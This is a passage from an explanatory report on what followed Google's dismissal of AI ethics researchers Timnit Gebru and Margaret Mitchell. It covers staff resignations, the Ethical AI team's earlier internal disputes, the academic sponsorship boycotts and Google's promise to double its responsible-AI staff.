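Two engineers quit over Gebru's exit before Google fired Mitchell. David Baker, an engineering director who worked on trust and safety, left on January 19, 2021, after more than 16 years at the company. In a letter posted to LinkedIn, he wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, announced on Twitter on February 3 that he had left. He blamed Google's "mistreatment" of Gebru and of April Curley, a Black diversity recruiter who said Google had fired her after she pressed it to hire more Black graduates. Google declined to comment on either resignation, according to CNN's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit*. It disputed Curley's account of her firing.

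### Who left, and what they said about it

Ghaffary (2021), in *Google Claims Commitment to Ethical AI*, reported for Recode that at least four employees had resigned by June 2021 and cited Gebru's firing. They included an engineering director, presumably Baker, and an AI research scientist. Four is a small number for a company of more than 130,000 people. Daws (2021) compared the early resignations with a previous revolt over a Pentagon contract for drone software, in which at least a dozen employees quit.

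Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, is the hardest case to classify. He resigned on April 6, with April 28 as his last day, after 14 years at Google, and went to Apple to lead a new AI research team. He had reason to be unhappy about both Gebru's dismissal and the February reorganization, and the dispute may well have pushed him out. But in his farewell email, which Grant and colleagues obtained, he mentioned neither woman nor the dispute and wrote that he was looking forward to his "next challenge".

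Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, stayed almost a year longer. Both went to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded in December 2021. Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022) dates both departures to Wednesday, February 2, 2022. But Hanna and Baker (2022) wrote in their resignation letters, which the Tech Workers Coalition reprinted in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*, that February 2 was Hanna's last day and that Baker planned to leave at the end of the month. The letters are the better evidence, and reporters probably gave both departures the same date because the news broke on the same day.

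Both letters mention the firings but also give other reasons. Hanna, a sociologist, wrote that she was quitting "because I'm tired". She argued that Google's hiring, promotion and complaint procedures favored white employees while appearing neutral. As evidence, she wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. She also recalled an executive telling staff that the division had too few Black women to report their workplace survey answers without risking their anonymity. She said senior managers had yelled at her and her colleagues when they pointed out harm that Google's products were doing.

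Baker joined in 2017 through a program that gave new graduates a lower-paid, fixed-term version of an engineering job, and at first gave Google the benefit of the doubt. In the letter, Baker describes gradually losing faith and coming to believe that Google's leaders no longer saw any reason to let employees influence the company's direction. Yet both authors praised the Ethical AI team. Baker had "never felt so valued, trusted, and encouraged" at work.

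Hanna's letter also bears on Dean's complaint that "Stochastic Parrots" had broken Google's two-week rule for review. Hanna cited an article in which the employee group Google Walkout found that nearly half the papers in Google's system were approved a day or less before their deadlines, and she said management never answered it. Several researchers also told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly. If they are right, the late submission was ordinary and explains very little about why Google ordered this paper withdrawn.

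### The team's standing before the firings

Google had often treated the team as an asset. In the fall of 2019 it gave Gebru a diversity award and asked her to represent the company at a conference, and in January 2020 it featured Mitchell's work in a blog post. Dean approved more positions for the team, and in spring 2020 he helped Gebru win a promotion.

Bloomberg interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers, and its main finding was that relations inside the company had been bad for at least two years before Gebru left. Mitchell's difficulties had begun before the team existed. When she tried to interest colleagues in fairness, some complained to human resources about her personality, and she said a representative told her she came across as unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional. Google said it found no evidence that anyone in human resources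 had used those words.

In late 2018, Mitchell and Gebru complained to Dean over lunch. They said managers gave women lower positions than less-qualified men, and Mitchell said colleagues left her off email chains and meeting invitations. Dean promised to look into their complaints, but he disputed that women were systematically placed too low and doubted that Mitchell's treatment was related to her sex. The complaints had some effect. Gebru was promoted after pointing out that a man with less experience had joined at a higher level, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors, according to Simonite. Mitchell kept thinking about the missing invitations statistically, asking how likely a male colleague was to be invited to the same meeting.

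The most serious allegation at that lunch concerned a researcher in Dean's group. Gebru and a colleague, Katherine Heller, had told their bosses that people at another institution where he also worked had accused him of sexual harassment. About a month later, Dean announced a significant research project and put the man in charge of it, several people told Bloomberg. Dean fired him in July 2019 for "leadership issues", a month after Google received complaints about his conduct on its premises. When the researcher threatened to sue, Google's lawyers suggested that the women who had reported him hire their own lawyers.

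Google said that it began investigating as soon as it received the reports from the other institution, that "many of these accounts are inaccurate" and that it acts firmly against employees who break its rules. Managers said at the time that they were waiting for the other employer to finish its inquiry. That could explain a delay in punishing him, but it's a poor reason to promote him in the meantime, if Bloomberg's sources have the order of events right.

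The team also had trouble getting its research done. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to use a public dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, to study whether a pedestrian's skin tone affected how well the software detected them, and how it handled people with wheelchairs or canes. Google's lawyers told the researchers to speak to Waymo first. Waymo's staff asked why they were interested in skin color and what they planned to do with the results, and the meetings went on for months before the project could proceed.

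A Waymo spokeswoman said the company wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate", and that it used a range of sensors and methods to reduce the risk of bias. Those concerns are reasonable, but the data were already public, so an outside researcher could presumably have started without all the meetings. Gebru's exit interrupted the study, which later resumed with Waymo entitled to review the results and decide whether the researchers could publish them. As with the Stochastic Parrots paper, people with an interest in the product had a say in whether criticism of it was published.

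Mitchell also spent a long time trying to persuade colleagues to call one kind of software "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition", because she thought "facial recognition" was less accurate and more likely to attract regulation. She had to bring in people two levels above her before anyone took the point seriously. Gebru said that when the team couldn't change things from inside, it sometimes published a paper and waited for outside attention to change things at Google. This was effective for a group with no formal power over products, and it explains why a dispute over a single paper mattered so much to the team.

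Dean's defenders thought the reports misjudged him. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who had known him for 30 years, called him "a good human being" and said he was distressed by what had happened. Dean and his wife had given $4 million to Howard University, a historically Black institution. But in an internal poll, his own staff's approval of his performance on diversity and inclusion fell by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%.

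Bloomberg also reported a new detail about the files Google accused Mitchell of taking. A person familiar with the matter said she had been sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and to other email addresses. This fits Google's claim that files left its systems, but it doesn't show who owned the other addresses.

### The team without its leads

Four months after Mitchell's dismissal, Google had not replaced either lead. The team was down to ten people, and members told Ghaffary they were largely managing themselves. They took turns running the weekly staff meeting and informally asked Gebru and Mitchell for advice. Two of them volunteered to keep other teams at Google informed about the group's work, which had been an important part of Mitchell's job. Newer members sometimes didn't know whom to ask about their salaries or how to use internal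 research tools. Some were thinking of leaving, and others feared Google would fire them if their research proved too controversial.

Croak was too senior to run the team from day to day. She had some earlier connection with its work. When Gebru mentioned the Stochastic Parrots paper to her in 2020, Croak said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, according to Simonite. She also talked informally with team members in the weeks before her appointment. One of them told Ghaffary that Croak had asked for help drafting a charter and said "you should have a say in how you're managed", but then disappeared for a month or two and came back with a finished organization. Croak told the team there had been a miscommunication about the announcement.

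The team had some chance to give its views before the reorganization, but it had no part in the decision. Several members thought Croak meant well. She apologized in meetings for the pain they were going through and kept asking for their views, but they doubted she had enough power to change how Google treated them. Google declined Ghaffary's request for comment on the team.

Some employees who disapproved of Google's conduct decided to stay. One employee elsewhere in the research division strongly objected to how its leaders had forced Gebru out but thought it would be "irresponsible for no one who cares about ethics to be here". Simonite found that even people who thought Gebru had behaved badly for a corporate researcher considered Google's response clumsy.

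### Distrust outside Google

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper, suspended Google's sponsorship a little over a week after Google fired Mitchell. Google had sponsored the conference every year since it began in 2018. Michael Ekstrand, an organizer, said in VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* that Google's sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community" that year.

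The suspension was limited. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, was also a sponsor, and Ekstrand told Times Higher Education (*Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*) that Google could apply again the next year on the same terms as anyone else. Gebru had helped found the conference, and she and Mitchell both held posts on its program committee, but Ekstrand said Gebru took no part in the decision.

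Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, turned down $60,000 from Google "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell". He had applied for the early-career professors' award in November 2020, partly because he thought the company was building an excellent ethical AI team. On March 10, 2021, Google offered him the money for a project on how companies use software that claims to detect emotions. A Google spokesperson said the company had made more than 6,500 academic and research grants in 15 years and that Stark was the first person to refuse one, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report. Stark, whose department had enough money without the award, acknowledged that many academics couldn't afford to do the same.

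A few others followed. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he could no longer accept its funding "in good conscience". Hadas Kress-Gazit, a roboticist at Cornell, and one other academic skipped a research event that Google had invited them to. On May 10, 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support underrepresented researchers, stopped taking sponsorship from Google. They wrote that it had set a "dangerous precedent" for what research, advocacy and retaliation the field would permit, and they invited Google's leaders to a meeting. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI.

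These refusals had almost no effect on Google. The largest machine-learning conferences did not join them, and the International Conference on Machine Learning remained open to Google's sponsorship for 2021. The greater risk was to recruitment and to the credibility of Google's research. At the February staff meeting, an employee had asked Dean about outsiders who said they would now read Google's papers "with more skepticism". He answered that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing cutting-edge work, including work on responsible AI. His answer addressed doubts about quality, but the skeptics were worried about what Google might cut from a paper or block from publication. As a more direct remedy, some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed in April that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how.

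### The promise to double the staff

On May 11, 2021, a day after the three groups' statement, Croak announced at a Wall Street Journal event that her organization would double to 200 researchers. She said Pichai had also committed to increasing its operating budget. Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a reprint of the Journal's report, gives no timeline for the growth beyond "in the coming years". Croak called the loss of Gebru and Mitchell a tragedy and said she had taken the job because she thought she could bring some stability.

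As an example of what the work could achieve, she also described Google software that detected abnormal heart rhythms when a person placed a finger on an Android phone. Her staff helped find that it made more errors on people with darker skin, and the developers had to fix this before release. The same month, critics attacked Google over a dermatology app whose test data included far too few people with dark skin. Ghaffary suggested that the Ethical AI team might have caught the problem if consulted. Nobody can know that, but the two cases show how much depended on product developers involving the ethics researchers early enough.

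One member of the team wrote on Twitter that the expansion was news to her. Dylan Baker, who still worked at Google then, said in Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* that extra staff "under these conditions is nothing but posturing", because executives would still block or fire people they found threatening. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had helped organize a 2018 walkout, said the company was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated". Her remark conflates the Ethical AI team with the whole organization, which Croak was promising to double and of which the team was only a small part. Baker's objection is harder to answer, since hiring would not protect researchers from their managers. Asked whether it cared more about appearances than about changing its practices, Google pointed to the ten teams it had brought together under Croak.

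A year later the promise was impossible to check. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Google would not give a timeline or any figures for staff or funding. Croak said in a statement that the teams were still growing and that Google was increasing its overall investment. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", but she had left in February, nine months into a plan with no deadline. Google had also moved its accessibility team out of the organization, so even a published total would have needed explanation.

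The sources conflict on whether Google had improved its review of research papers. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* listed a revised process, meant to be more consistent and transparent, among the changes made after "a prominent researcher left". It also said the company had appointed specialists to review sensitive exits and more than doubled its retention staff, both of which Dean had promised in February. But Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the review process. Hanna called the process "arbitrary" and said a paper's reception depended heavily on which reviewer it got.

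Doshi and Lemoine, who still worked for Google, were more hopeful. Lemoine told Tech Brew that the product teams that sought ethics reviews were the ones customers contacted when something went wrong. Google may therefore have been improving the ethics of some products while researchers who criticized it felt no safer. The evidence for both claims is mostly testimony, and Google withheld the figures that would have tested its account.

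### Croak, Mitchell and Gebru since

Marian Croak's Google biography lists her as vice president of responsible AI and human-centered technology. The latest news in it is from 2022, before Google moved her organization's teams to DeepMind, so it is weak evidence that she holds the post in 2026. Later in 2021, Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Gebru went on to lead DAIR, which in 2024 worked with two German institutions on a report about the exploitation of content moderators and workers who label data for AI systems.
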